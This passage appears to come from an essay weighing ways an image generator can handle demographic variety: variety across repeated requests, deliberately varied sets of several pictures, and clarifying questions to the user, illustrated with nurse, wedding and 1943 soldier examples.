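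**Variety across repeated requests** is a less demanding standard. OpenAI's version counts a prompt as varied if 20 attempts produce more than one race or gender. The company therefore doesn't have to defend an exact percentage, and context can still rule some options out. But 19 women and one man would pass, and a user who asks once sees no variety.

Showing several pictures at once deals with both problems better if the system varies them deliberately instead of leaving the mix to chance. If a generator draws women 90% of the time, only 34% of sets of four independent pictures will include at least one man. If the system deliberately includes both, everyone who had a man or a woman in mind will find at least one suitable picture, and three of the four can still be women.

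**A question** replaces the guess with the user's answer, which makes it the best choice when a mistake would be serious or when one reply settles many details. The answer to "Where is the wedding, and who is getting married?" would determine the clothes, the setting and the couple. But most people who ask for a picture of a nurse just want the picture, and a system that asked about race every time someone requested a person would soon become irritating. It would also have to skip questions that the prompt already answers. "A German soldier in 1943" already settles the question of race, so it might be more useful to ask whether the soldier is in Russia or Italy.
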